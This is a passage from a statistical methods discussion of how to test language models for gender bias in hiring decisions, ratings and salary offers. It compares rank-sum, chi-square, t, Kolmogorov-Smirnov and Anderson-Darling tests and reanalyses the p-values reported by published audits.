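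A newer alternative, the C² test, uses a better variance estimate. According to Oku, it remains accurate at a significance threshold of 0.005 as long as each group has at least 15 members, whereas the Brunner-Munzel test is not accurate at that threshold. This could matter to auditors who run many comparisons and need a strict threshold, but major statistical packages may take some time to add the C² test.

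In an audit with thousands of ratings and groups of equal size, the rank-sum and Brunner-Munzel tests will usually agree. The Brunner-Munzel test still seems the better default because it also gives a confidence interval for an easily understood quantity.

### Chi-square, the t-test and ordinal regression

Rank tests have three main alternatives for ratings on a bounded scale. A hypothetical audit with 500 ratings per group shows how these methods can differ.

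| Rating | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 35 | 85 | 200 | 110 | 70 |
| Men's names | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

The women's ratings are slightly higher throughout. The rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.008, and the probability of superiority is 0.55. A chi-square test on the five categories gives a p-value of 0.10. It has four degrees of freedom and tests for any pattern of differences, so it is less sensitive to a consistent shift in one direction.

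The chi-square test works best when the difference between groups has no consistent direction. For the model that scatters women's ratings around 8, with 100 answers per group in the stated proportions, chi-square is 51 and the p-value is below one in a billion. The rank-sum test detects no difference, because $U$ equals its expected value.

The *t-test* compares means and gives a p-value of 0.006 for the table above, almost the same as the rank-sum test. It treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which nobody can verify for a language model's ratings. Non-normal data matter little in a large audit, since averages of thousands of bounded ratings follow the normal curve closely. Unequal spreads also matter little if the auditor uses Welch's version, whose false positive rate stayed close to 5 percent in the simulation by Ammous and colleagues.

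The t-test is the right choice when an employer will use the average, for instance by adding up a candidate's ratings on several criteria. It and the rank-sum test can give different answers about which group the model favours. If every man gets an 8, while 80 percent of women get a 9 and the rest get a 3, the men have the higher mean (8 against 7.8), but the probability of superiority for women is 0.80. An employer who interviews only candidates rated 9 or above would interview only women.

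Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls that differed only in a cue to religion, gender or race, and asked for one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. The audit had 15 pairs of scenarios in English and Mandarin, with 30 repetitions of each version, for 19,800 answers. Guey and colleagues numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and used t-tests to compare the means for each model, scenario and language.

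The cues mattered mainly when the urgency was unclear. In calls about violence in progress, the average absolute gap between versions was 0.015 levels. In more ambiguous calls, such as one about a bag left in a subway station, it was 0.207. Guey and colleagues compared the two sets of gaps with a t-test ($p = 5.5\times10^{-10}$) and used the Mann-Whitney test as a check ($p = 1.5\times10^{-14}$).

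This agreement suggests that a few very large gaps did not distort the t-test. The comparison still assumes equal steps between priority levels, because each gap was already a difference between two means. Moving a call from "no police" to "non-urgent" counts as much as moving it from "more urgent" to "officers needed immediately", though the consequences for the person described are quite different. Running the Mann-Whitney test on the priority levels themselves would have avoided this assumption.

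*Ordinal regression* keeps the order of the ratings and can take other variables into account. The most common form models the odds that a rating exceeds each point $k$ on the scale:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating} > k)}{P(\text{rating} \le k)} = \alpha_k + \beta x,$$

where $x$ is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. The $\alpha_k$ describe how the model uses the scale, and $\beta$ describes the effect of the name. In the table above, the odds of exceeding a given rating are between 1.31 and 1.48 times as high for women, depending on the rating, and the regression summarises these as a single odds ratio of roughly 1.4.

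When the group is the only variable, ordinal regression adds little, since its score test is essentially the rank-sum test. It is more useful when an audit combines many résumés, prompt wordings and models, because each can have its own term. But it assumes that $\beta$ is the same at every point on the scale. For the model that scatters women's ratings, a woman's name lowers the odds of exceeding 6 and raises the odds of exceeding 9, so a single $\beta$ would be close to zero and hide both effects.

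### How models use rating scales

Models' ratings on a ten-point scale rarely spread across all ten points. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked twelve models to rate a better and a worse answer to each of 5,000 prompts. The better answers nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and the worse ones scored only slightly lower. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in about 42 percent of cases and InternLM2.5 20B in 69 percent. On the ten-point scale, these shares fell to 27 and 34 percent.

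The ratings also varied from run to run. Across ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 percent of the time.

Only some models crowd their scores at the top of the scale. On the mathematics problems, Son and colleagues found that two Qwen3 models put most of their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet all avoided the ends of the scale when scoring patients' clock drawings from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 percent of the drawings that deserved one, and a 0 to 35 percent of those that deserved a 0. Showing it 30 scored examples raised these figures to 52 and 41 percent.

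None of these studies used résumés, so an auditor should check how the model distributes its ratings before relying on them. That distribution can have a large effect on the test's power. When a name changes the odds of exceeding every point on the scale by the same small factor, the information in each rating is proportional to $1 - \sum_j p_j^3$, where $p_j$ is the share of all ratings at value $j$. The table applies this formula to the effect in the earlier chi-square example, an increase of 0.12 in log-odds, with 3,000 independent answers per group.

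| How the model distributes its answers | $1 - \sum p_j^3$ | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten ratings | 0.99 | 76% |
| 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent on five ratings | 0.92 | 73% |
| Yes or no, half of each | 0.75 | 64% |
| 90 percent on one rating, 5 percent on either side | 0.27 | 29% |
| 97 percent on one rating, 3 percent on the next | 0.09 | 12% |

Avoiding the extremes of the scale reduces power only slightly. A model that uses only the middle four points of a six-point scale, in equal shares, still scores 0.94 on this measure. Power falls much more when ratings are concentrated on a single value. A model that answers 8 to nearly everything gives the auditor less information than a yes-or-no question with evenly divided answers.

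One remedy is to replace the sampled rating with a weighted average of all possible ratings. Girrbach and colleagues weighted each rating by the probability that the model assigns to it. If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the average is 8.3. Using the average removes most ties and all of the randomness from sampling, but the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities.

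### The rating results of the running example

For ratings, Gerszberg and colleagues report these p-values with the plain wording and with the DEI statement.

| Model | Names, women and men: plain | DEI | Pronouns, women and men: plain | DEI | Pronouns, men and non-binary: plain | DEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.017 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
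| GPT-4 | not run | not run | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.31 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

With the plain wording, women's and men's ratings differ significantly in two of six models tested with names and two of seven tested with pronouns. With the DEI statement, they differ significantly in four models in each case. Under either wording, ratings differ most clearly between "he/him" and "they/them", with significant differences in six of seven models, while ratings for "she/her" and "they/them" don't differ significantly in any. Gerszberg and colleagues report that the models generally rated non-binary candidates highest and women above men, so women's ratings may be too close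 to those of non-binary candidates for the test to detect a difference.

Most of these p-values are far less extreme than the ones for hiring. For GPT-3.5 with pronouns and the DEI statement, the hiring p-value is $4\times10^{-87}$, but the rating p-value for women against men is 0.24. The yes-or-no hiring answers revealed much more bias than the ratings did, although Salinas and colleagues had suspected that such answers are too coarse to reveal it. Perhaps the name influenced the model's assessment of a candidate's qualifications less than its hiring decision, or perhaps most ratings fell on one or two values. The paper charts average ratings but not how often each rating occurred, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

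If the p-values come from the rank-sum test, they limit how large the gaps can have been. The smallest p-value in the paper's rating results is about three in a billion, for Gemini's ratings of "he/him" and "they/them" candidates when the prompt included the DEI statement and a request for a reason. With nearly 3,000 ratings per group, that corresponds to a probability of superiority of at most about 0.54, and less if there were many ties.

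## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for salary figures

A salary offer can be any amount, unlike a hiring decision, which has two categories, or a rating on a ten-point scale. Gerszberg and colleagues compared offers with the *two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, which is based on work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov in the 1930s. The test compares the cumulative distributions directly. At every amount, it compares the share of women offered that amount or less with the share of men.

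### The largest gap between two curves

Suppose a model offers salaries of 82, 85, 88, 91, 94 and 105 thousand dollars to six candidates with women's names, and 87, 96, 97, 99, 103 and 110 thousand to six with men's names. The table shows how many candidates in each group have an offer at or below each amount.

| Thousands of dollars | 82 | 85 | 87 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 103 | 105 | 110 |
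|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Men's names | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, $F_W$ for women and $F_M$ for men:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_W(x) - F_M(x)\right|$$

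Here the largest gap is at 94,000 dollars. Five of the six women have an offer of that size or less, but only one of the six men does, so $D$ = 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

Of the 924 ways to label six of the twelve offers "woman", 132 give a $D$ of at least 0.67, so the exact p-value is 0.14. The women's offers are nearly 8,000 dollars lower on average, but six offers per group are too few to rule out chance.

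### From the gap to a p-value

For large groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, a formula gives a good approximation:

$$p \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k-1}e^{-2k^2\lambda^2}, \qquad \lambda = D\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}$$

The p-value is 0.05 when $\lambda$ is 1.358. With $n$ answers in each group, the test therefore rejects at the 5 percent level when $D$ is larger than

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

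The critical value is 0.19 for 100 answers per group and 0.035 for 3,000. In an audit as large as the running example, the two curves must be at least 3.5 percentage points apart at some salary (106 answers in 3,000) for the difference to be significant.

$D$ is almost never zero, even for an unbiased model, because it measures the largest difference between two random samples' cumulative distributions. With 3,000 independent answers per group, all drawn from the same distribution, $D$ averages about 2.2 percentage points, so a reported gap of 2 points in an audit of this size is probably noise.

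When both groups have $n$ answers, $D$ is always a multiple of $1/n$, so only certain p-values are possible. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Bubeliny, 2011) gives an example with 50 answers per group, where a $D$ of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.068 and the next possible value, 0.28, has a p-value of 0.039. A test at the nominal 5 percent level therefore has an actual level of 3.9 percent.

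Software can count the possible arrangements exactly instead of using the approximate formula. SciPy, a widely used Python library, tries this when both groups have fewer than 10,000 answers. R switches to the formula much sooner, once the product of the group sizes reaches 10,000, according to R Documentation's *ks.test*. Rounding errors can affect exact counts for large groups, and *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values* (Viehmann, 2021) offers a simple fix.

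### Recovering $D$ from a published p-value

Gerszberg and colleagues report p-values for pay but not $D$. A reader can recover it by running the formula backwards. For small p-values only the first term matters, and with $n$ answers in each group

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}.$$

This shortcut is too rough for larger p-values, but you can easily try whole numbers of answers in the full formula until one fits. With 3,000 answers per gender, gaps of 78, 79 and 80 answers give p-values of 0.2626, 0.2493 and 0.2365, respectively. The audit's tables contain 0.2493 three times, for two different models, which would be a strange coincidence if p-values could take any value. Similarly, 0.4429 corresponds to a gap of 67 answers and 0.9176 to a gap of 43.

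The plain wording with gendered names gave a p-value of $1.060\times10^{-9}$ for the model labelled Llama 2 70B. That corresponds to a gap of 253 in 3,000, or a $D$ of 0.084. The team's software evidently used the exact method, which gives the same p-value for this gap, whereas the large-sample formula would give $1.083\times10^{-9}$.

Gemini's results provide a further check, because its 119 résumés gave only 2,975 answers per gender. Its p-value of 0.3009 matches a gap of 75 out of 2,975 answers, but no gap out of 3,000.

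These matches show that the software treated all 3,000 answers per gender as independent observations, although they concern only 120 résumés. The software therefore calculated the p-values correctly, but the assumption of independence is doubtful.

There is also some doubt about which model produced the most extreme result with names. The audit's list of model versions gives the same 13-billion-parameter model for both "LLaMA 13B" and "LLaMA 70B". This is probably an error in the list, since the two labels have very different results, with $D$ values of 0.031 and 0.084.

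### Direction, money and the pay results

The table gives the audit's p-values for women's pay against men's, followed in brackets by the recovered $D$ in percentage points.

| Model | Names, plain | Names, DEI | Pronouns, plain | Pronouns, DEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.30 (2.5) | 0.07 (3.3) | 0.18 (2.9) | 0.58 (2.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 (3.4) | 0.92 (1.4) | 0.0004 (5.3) | 0.001 (4.9) |
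| GPT-4 | not run | not run | 0.16 (2.9) | 0.35 (2.4) |
| Llama 2 70B | $1\times10^{-9}$ (8.4) | $6\times10^{-9}$ (8.1) | $3\times10^{-19}$ (12.0) | $1\times10^{-12}$ (9.7) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.11 (3.1) | 0.24 (2.7) | 0.04 (3.6) | 0.04 (3.6) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0001 (5.6) | 0.004 (4.6) | $4\times10^{-15}$ (10.6) | $7\times10^{-18}$ (11.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 (2.6) | 0.52 (2.1) | 0.015 (4.0) | 0.0002 (5.5) |

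Two of six models show a significant difference with names, and five of seven do with pronouns, regardless of the prompt's wording. The DEI statement, which sharply widened the gaps in hiring, had little effect on pay.

These numbers don't show which gender the model offered more, because $D$ ignores the sign of the gap. SciPy returns the sign and the salary at which the largest gap occurs, and auditors should report both. The sign is easy to misread. If the women's cumulative distribution is higher at some salary, a larger share of women than men have offers at or below it, so women are doing worse at that point.

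Gerszberg and colleagues show the direction of the difference in a separate chart. For each model, they take the share of men's offers above the mean and subtract the share of other candidates' offers above it. They also report that every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less than men on average.

This difference in shares is the vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions at the mean, so it can't be larger than $D$ if both calculations used the same standardised offers. The largest difference the audit mentions is almost 16 points, between men and non-binary candidates for Llama 2 7B. The recovered values of $D$ for that comparison are 13.1, 14.6, 15.2 and 16.2 points across the four prompt wordings. The audit's figure therefore probably comes from the last wording, which includes both the DEI statement and a request for a reason. If so, the two curves for that wording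 must be almost as far apart at the mean as they are anywhere.

$D$ also doesn't measure the size of a gap in dollars. Bubeliny notes that it stays the same when any increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms, is applied to both groups' values. In the small example, the model could raise the highest man's offer from 110,000 dollars to 1.1 million without changing $D$. If a model offered every man 100,000 dollars and every woman 99,999, $D$ would be 1, its highest possible value, even though the offers differ by only one dollar. A model that cut the offers of 2 percent of women by 50,000 dollars would cost women an average of 1,000 dollars, but the true gap between the curves would be at most 2 percentage points, too small for the test to detect reliably with 3,000 answers per group.

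Converting $D$ to dollars requires knowing how much the offers vary. If both genders' standardised offers were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a $D$ of 0.084 would mean women's offers were about 0.21 standard deviations lower than men's. That is roughly 1,000 dollars if a model's offers for the same résumé typically have a standard deviation of 5,000 dollars, and 4,200 dollars if it is 20,000.

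The audit's widest pay gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women got 89 cents for every dollar offered to men when pronouns and the DEI statement were included. No other model had a gap of more than 10 cents in any field. Yet across all fields under the same conditions, Mistral's p-value was 0.0002, far larger than Llama 2 7B's $7\times10^{-18}$. The most likely reason is that Mistral's offers for the same résumé vary more in dollars, so a given pay gap becomes smaller once the team divides it by the spread.

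The consulting figure comes from only five résumés, or 125 offers per gender, and the audit reports no separate test for it. Across all fields, the gap shrinks to under 3 cents.

Gerszberg and colleagues describe these gaps as notably smaller than the one in the American labour market, where women working full time earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned. This comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the national figure covers men and women in different jobs with different experience, while the audit compares offers for identical résumés, where there should be no gap.

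### Round figures and ties

The usual p-value for $D$ assumes that no two salaries are equal, but language models constantly repeat salaries because they tend to give round numbers. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 prompts each, asking what salary a new graduate joining Google should request or Google should offer. The median salaries for different pronouns were usually identical, and otherwise typically differed by 2,500 or 5,000 dollars.

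The median is a poor summary of a pay gap when the answers are round figures, because a slight shift in the answers can move it to the next round number or leave it unchanged. When speaking to the employee, GPT-4 Turbo recommended 1,324 dollars more on average for "he" than for "she", with a p-value below $10^{-15}$, but the medians were identical. GPT-4o's average gap was smaller, at 809 dollars, but its medians differed by 5,000 dollars.

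Rounding can change $D$ too. If the model in the small example rounds its twelve offers to the nearest 5,000 dollars, the largest gap falls from four candidates to three. The standard p-value for a gap of three is 0.47. Shuffling the labels on the rounded offers gives a lower p-value, 0.42, because ties leave fewer points at which a large gap can appear by chance.

The error can be much bigger than that. R Documentation includes an example with ties, with five values in one group and seven in the other. $D$ is 3/7 and the correct p-value is 0.24, but a calculation that assumes no ties would give 0.55. As an extreme case, a model might only ever offer 90,000 or 100,000 dollars, each about half of the time. If each group has 3,000 answers and one group gets the higher offer 79 more times than the other, the standard p-value is 0.25, although a chi-square test on the two amounts gives 0.04.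 The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would falsely reject in only 0.7 percent of such audits instead of the intended 5 percent, so it would miss many real differences.

A permutation test solves the problem by recalculating $D$ after each of many random shuffles of the group labels. R offers this as an option, with 2,000 shuffles by default. The smallest p-value that 2,000 shuffles can produce is about 0.0005, so an auditor with a stricter threshold needs more. The R package *KSgeneral*, by Dimitrova, Jia and colleagues, provides an exact version that handles ties even in very large samples.

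Methods labelled "exact" do not always account for ties. SciPy's exact method assumes continuous data, and R's default method accounts for ties only in small samples. With 3,000 answers per group, R issues a warning and uses the approximation by default.

In the running example, ties probably made the published p-values only slightly too large. Once the team has standardised the offers, 90,000 dollars becomes a different number for each résumé, so ties between résumés mostly disappear. Ties within a résumé remain, but they involve at most 50 of the 6,000 offers in a comparison.

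Correcting for ties can also expose other problems. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) found that sorting energies into bins made the p-values too large. Computing p-values by permutation removed that bias, but in some of the study's checks they were then skewed even more towards zero than the standard ones. In a salary audit, ties could likewise make p-values too large, while multiple answers about the same résumé could make them too small.

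### The argument from non-normality

Gerszberg and colleagues chose non-parametric tests because a preliminary check indicated that their data were neither normal nor log-normal. Geiger and colleagues likewise ruled out t-tests because their salaries were not normal and had unequal variances. Auditors commonly argue that because a test shows their data are not normal, and comparing means requires normal data, they must use a non-parametric test. The test result is usually true but uninformative. In large audits, comparing means does not require normal data, so non-normality does not force the auditor to use a non-parametric test.

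The check in the running example was a *one-sample* Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve. Its standard p-value is valid only if the auditor specifies the curve in advance. Estimating the curve's mean and standard deviation from the same data moves the curve towards the data, which makes the gap too small and the p-value too large.

Forêt, Wilson and Burden (2009), in *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences*, demonstrated the problem by testing 10,000 samples, each of 2,500 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, when the test used the true mean and standard deviation, but were heavily skewed towards 1 when it used estimates from the sample. Earlier studies of DNA sequences had made this mistake and so overstated how well their data fitted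 a normal curve. The Lilliefors test, published in 1967, uses critical values corrected for estimated parameters.

This mistake makes non-normality harder to detect, so the team in the running example can still conclude that the salaries are not normal, even if it estimated the curve from the data.

But almost any large set of salaries would fail such a test. If a model's offers followed a perfect bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, except that the model rounded them to the nearest 5,000, about 10 percent would land on the central figure. That jump in the cumulative distribution alone would put the data about 5 percentage points away from any smooth curve, and with 3,000 offers, a gap of 2.5 points is enough to reject normality. Forêt and colleagues found that p-values in their own data fell as samples grew, because the true distribution never matched the theoretical one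 exactly. They concluded that the test was little help in judging whether the normal curve was a good enough approximation, so they measured the approximation's errors directly.

A t-test comparing mean salaries in large groups needs the difference between the two averages to be approximately normal, even if individual salaries are not. Averaging ensures this unless a few extreme values dominate. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is 0 for a bell curve. Averaging $n$ independent values divides it by $\sqrt{n}$, so strongly lopsided salaries with a skewness of 1.75 give an average with a skewness of only 0.03 when $n$ is 3,000. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then cancels most of the remaining skewness.

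Unequal variances are not a serious obstacle either, because Welch's version of the t-test allows for them in its standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_W^2}{n_W}+\frac{s_M^2}{n_M}},$$

where $s_W$ and $s_M$ are the standard deviations of the women's and men's offers. If both are 20,000 dollars and each group has 3,000 independent offers, the standard error is 516 dollars and the 95 percent margin of error is about 1,000.

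Even if the t-test were unsuitable, the auditor could still compare means with a non-parametric test, by repeatedly shuffling the labels and recalculating the difference in mean salary, which is in dollars. Non-normality is therefore not a reason to choose the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test in particular.

Single extreme values hardly affect the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is an advantage over comparing means. If a program misreads one of 3,000 offers to women as 9 million dollars instead of 90,000, the women's average rises by nearly 3,000 dollars, while $D$ changes by at most 1/3,000. An auditor who compares means has to check for such errors first.

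In another part of their audit, Geiger and colleagues compared means, using ordinary least-squares regression to estimate how much the candidate's university and degree subject changed the average salary in the same offers. Their reason for treating gender differently was more ethical than statistical. They tested whether gender had any effect because it should have none, but measured the size of the university and subject effects because those factors may legitimately influence pay. This reasoning supports measuring the effect of university, but it doesn't justify leaving out a margin of error in dollars for the effect of gender.

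### Reporting the gap in dollars

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked language models for advice on negotiating a job offer. In their first study, they sent 6,000 open-ended requests from fictitious candidates who stated their gender, half women and half men. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and worked in one of three occupations. On average, the models recommended $2,408 more for men, with a standard error of $159 and a 95 percent confidence interval from $2,097 to $2,720.

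The second study used names and pronouns and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, and every p-value was below 0.001. Measured by *Cohen's d* (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation), the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56.

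The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would have found significant differences in these models too. If the salaries roughly followed bell curves, even a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would give a p-value of about $10^{-13}$ with 10,000 independent answers per gender. But p-values alone would not show that one model's gap was ten times as large in dollars as another's. For pay, the mean gap with its confidence interval seems the better main result, with $D$ as a check for differences that the mean might miss. Margins of error are easy to calculate, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that they were largely absent from question-and-answer tests of language models.

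Averages across models need more care. Born and colleagues report a pooled gap of 5,820 dollars (confidence interval 5,547 to 6,092), but warn that the figure depends on how much weight each model gets. The interval reflects randomness in the four models' answers, not uncertainty about which models people will use. Born and colleagues therefore emphasise the results for each model and that all four gaps are in the same direction.

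Their audit also found differences that no test on target salaries could have detected. Each model gave a salary range as well as a target, and the ranges were on average $2,961 wider for men. The models then ranked 25 negotiable terms by priority. The odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The corresponding odds ratio was 2.26 for parental leave, but only 0.61 for stock options and other equity. The priorities closely followed the results of a separate survey in which 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each term with the role of caregiver or breadwinner.

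## Which differences in location and shape each test detects

A model can treat two groups differently by lowering every woman's salary offer slightly, spreading women's ratings more widely, or cutting a few women's offers drastically. The rank-sum and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests differ greatly in how well they detect each of these differences. An auditor can also use the chi-square test by sorting salary offers into bins, such as ten that each hold a tenth of all offers. Large-sample formulas give the power of each test, assuming independent answers and a 5 percent significance threshold.

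### A small shift of the whole distribution

Suppose a model's offers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, and the model offers every woman 1,500 dollars less than it would offer a man. With 3,000 answers per group, the rank-sum test detects this difference about 81 percent of the time, almost as often as the t-test (83 percent). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects it about 70 percent of the time and would need roughly 30 percent more answers to match the rank-sum test. Chi-square on ten bins detects it only 45 percent of the time.

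The rank-sum test does well because it adds up a slight disadvantage over every pair of offers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the gap at a single salary, and here the true gap is never more than 3 percentage points. Chi-square ignores the order of the bins, so it treats a consistent drift the same as scattered ups and downs. Coarser bins raise its power here, to 57 percent with five bins and 64 percent with two, one on each side of the overall median.

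Published simulations also show that chi-square tests can lose power when they use many bins. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) tested whether single samples fitted a theoretical curve, a problem related to comparing two samples. In the group of cases it labels "mixed", the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had an average power of 50 percent, while the chi-square tests had 44 to 46 percent with few bins and 29 to 32 percent with many.

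The order is similar for ratings, but ties matter more. In the earlier example with 500 ratings per group, where women's ratings were slightly higher throughout, the rank-sum p-value was 0.008 and the chi-square p-value was 0.10. The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov formula gives 0.33, mostly because it assumes there are no ties. Computing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value by shuffling the group labels instead gives about 0.09.

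### Equal centres, unequal spread

The rank-sum test does much worse when the groups differ only in spread. For example, a model might always rate one group 7 and rate the other 6 or 8 equally often. The second group's rating is then higher in half of all pairs and lower in the other half, so the probability of superiority is exactly 0.5. But the cumulative distributions differ by 50 percentage points at both 6 and 7. With only 20 answers per group in these proportions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is about 0.01 and the chi-square p-value is a few in a billion.

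The rank-sum test will still reject in about 14 percent of such audits. Its statistic depends entirely on the share of 8s in the scattered group, which varies by a third more than the standard formula assumes. These rejections don't help detect the difference in spread, because they don't become more frequent with more data and each group appears favoured equally often.

Real differences in spread are usually less stark. If two groups' salaries follow bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $D$ is about 0.097. That is small for a difference with serious consequences, because 9 percent of the wider group get offers more than two units above the centre, compared with 2 percent of the narrower group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's 5 percent critical value falls to 0.097 only when each group has about 390 answers. With 200 per group, the test detects the difference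 a little more than half the time, while chi-square on ten bins detects it about 94 percent of the time.

Simulation studies agree that neither of the running example's tests for ratings and salaries is a good choice for detecting differences in spread. In *Combining Stochastic Tendency and Distribution Overlap Towards Improved Nonparametric Effect Measures* (2023), the rank-sum test could not detect pure changes in spread, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had the least power of the remaining tests. *A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (2018) also advises against the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for such differences. *Two-sample Bayesian nonparametric goodness-of-fit test* (2014) tried five kinds of difference and found the rank-sum test useful for only two, a shift between bell curves and a difference in rate between exponential distributions. The test was of no use for detecting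 a wider spread or a distribution with two peaks.

An auditor who cares specifically about spread should test it directly. The *F test* compares two variances, and for normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 it reaches 80 percent power with only about 50 answers per group. But it depends heavily on the data being normal. For a model's salary answers, subtracting each group's median and then comparing the spreads by shuffling the group labels would be safer.

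### Rare, extreme answers

Both tests have trouble detecting a model that cuts the offers of only 2 percent of women, as in the earlier example. Even if those offers fall far below everyone else's, $D$ is only 0.02, which equals the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's critical value at about 9,200 answers per group. With 3,000 answers per group, that test detects the problem about 21 percent of the time. The rank-sum test detects it 27 percent of the time, because moving 2 percent of women to the bottom changes the probability of superiority from 0.50 to just 0.49. Neither test takes account of how far below the others these offers fall.

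The t-test compares averages, so its result depends on how much the model cuts some women's offers. If the standard deviation is 20,000 dollars and the model cuts those offers by 80,000 dollars, the test detects the difference about 82 percent of the time.

Two relatives of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test use the gap between the cumulative distributions at every answer, not just where it is largest. The *Cramér-von Mises test* averages the squared gap over all $N$ pooled answers. The *Anderson-Darling test* does the same, but first divides each squared gap by $H(1-H)$, where $H$ is the share of all answers at or below that point:

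$$W^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,\operatorname{avg}\left[(F_W-F_M)^2\right], \qquad A^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,\operatorname{avg}\left[\frac{(F_W-F_M)^2}{H(1-H)}\right]$$

The Anderson-Darling test gives more weight to gaps in the tails because chance produces smaller gaps there than in the middle. Near the lowest salary both curves must be close to zero, so a gap of 2 points there is much more surprising than one at the median. At the first percentile, the test weights a squared gap about 25 times as heavily as at the median. This raises its power to detect the 2 percent of very low offers to about two-thirds, compared with 21 percent for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The Cramér-von Mises test lacks this weighting and does about as badly as the rank-sum test.

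*Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) compares the three tests in simulations designed for medical research. Each simulated data set had three groups, two drawn from the same bell curve and one altered. Linden moved values near the 5th and 95th percentiles outwards by five standard deviations to alter the tails, and values near the 25th and 75th percentiles outwards by 0.6 standard deviations to alter the middle. A further version shifted the whole group by 0.1 standard deviations. These are the results for 4,000 observations in total.

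| Altered group | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Cramér-von Mises | Anderson-Darling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values near the quartiles moved | 98% | 58% | 71% |
| Values in the tails moved | 6% | 7% | 62% |
| Whole group shifted | 44% | 51% | 53% |

When the difference was in the tails, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Cramér-von Mises tests rejected hardly more often than by chance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was clearly the best when the difference was concentrated near the quartiles, because such a difference produces one sharp gap between the cumulative distributions. Linden had found the same ordering for two groups in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (2026). The reasons for the ordering will also apply to an audit, though the exact percentages won't, because his observations carried unequal weights, as data from medical studies often do.

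All three tests had less power with three groups than with two. The altered group differed from the others by the same amount, but chance alone produces larger statistics when there are more groups, so the critical value rises. This is another reason to compare pairs directly in an audit with three pronoun groups.

Linden recommends the Anderson-Darling test as a general default. For salaries, it seems to complement the mean gap better than $D$ does, because the differences a mean is likely to miss are often in both tails. He warns that a large block of tied values can produce a significant result on its own, so an auditor whose model offers 100,000 dollars to a third of candidates should look at that figure separately.

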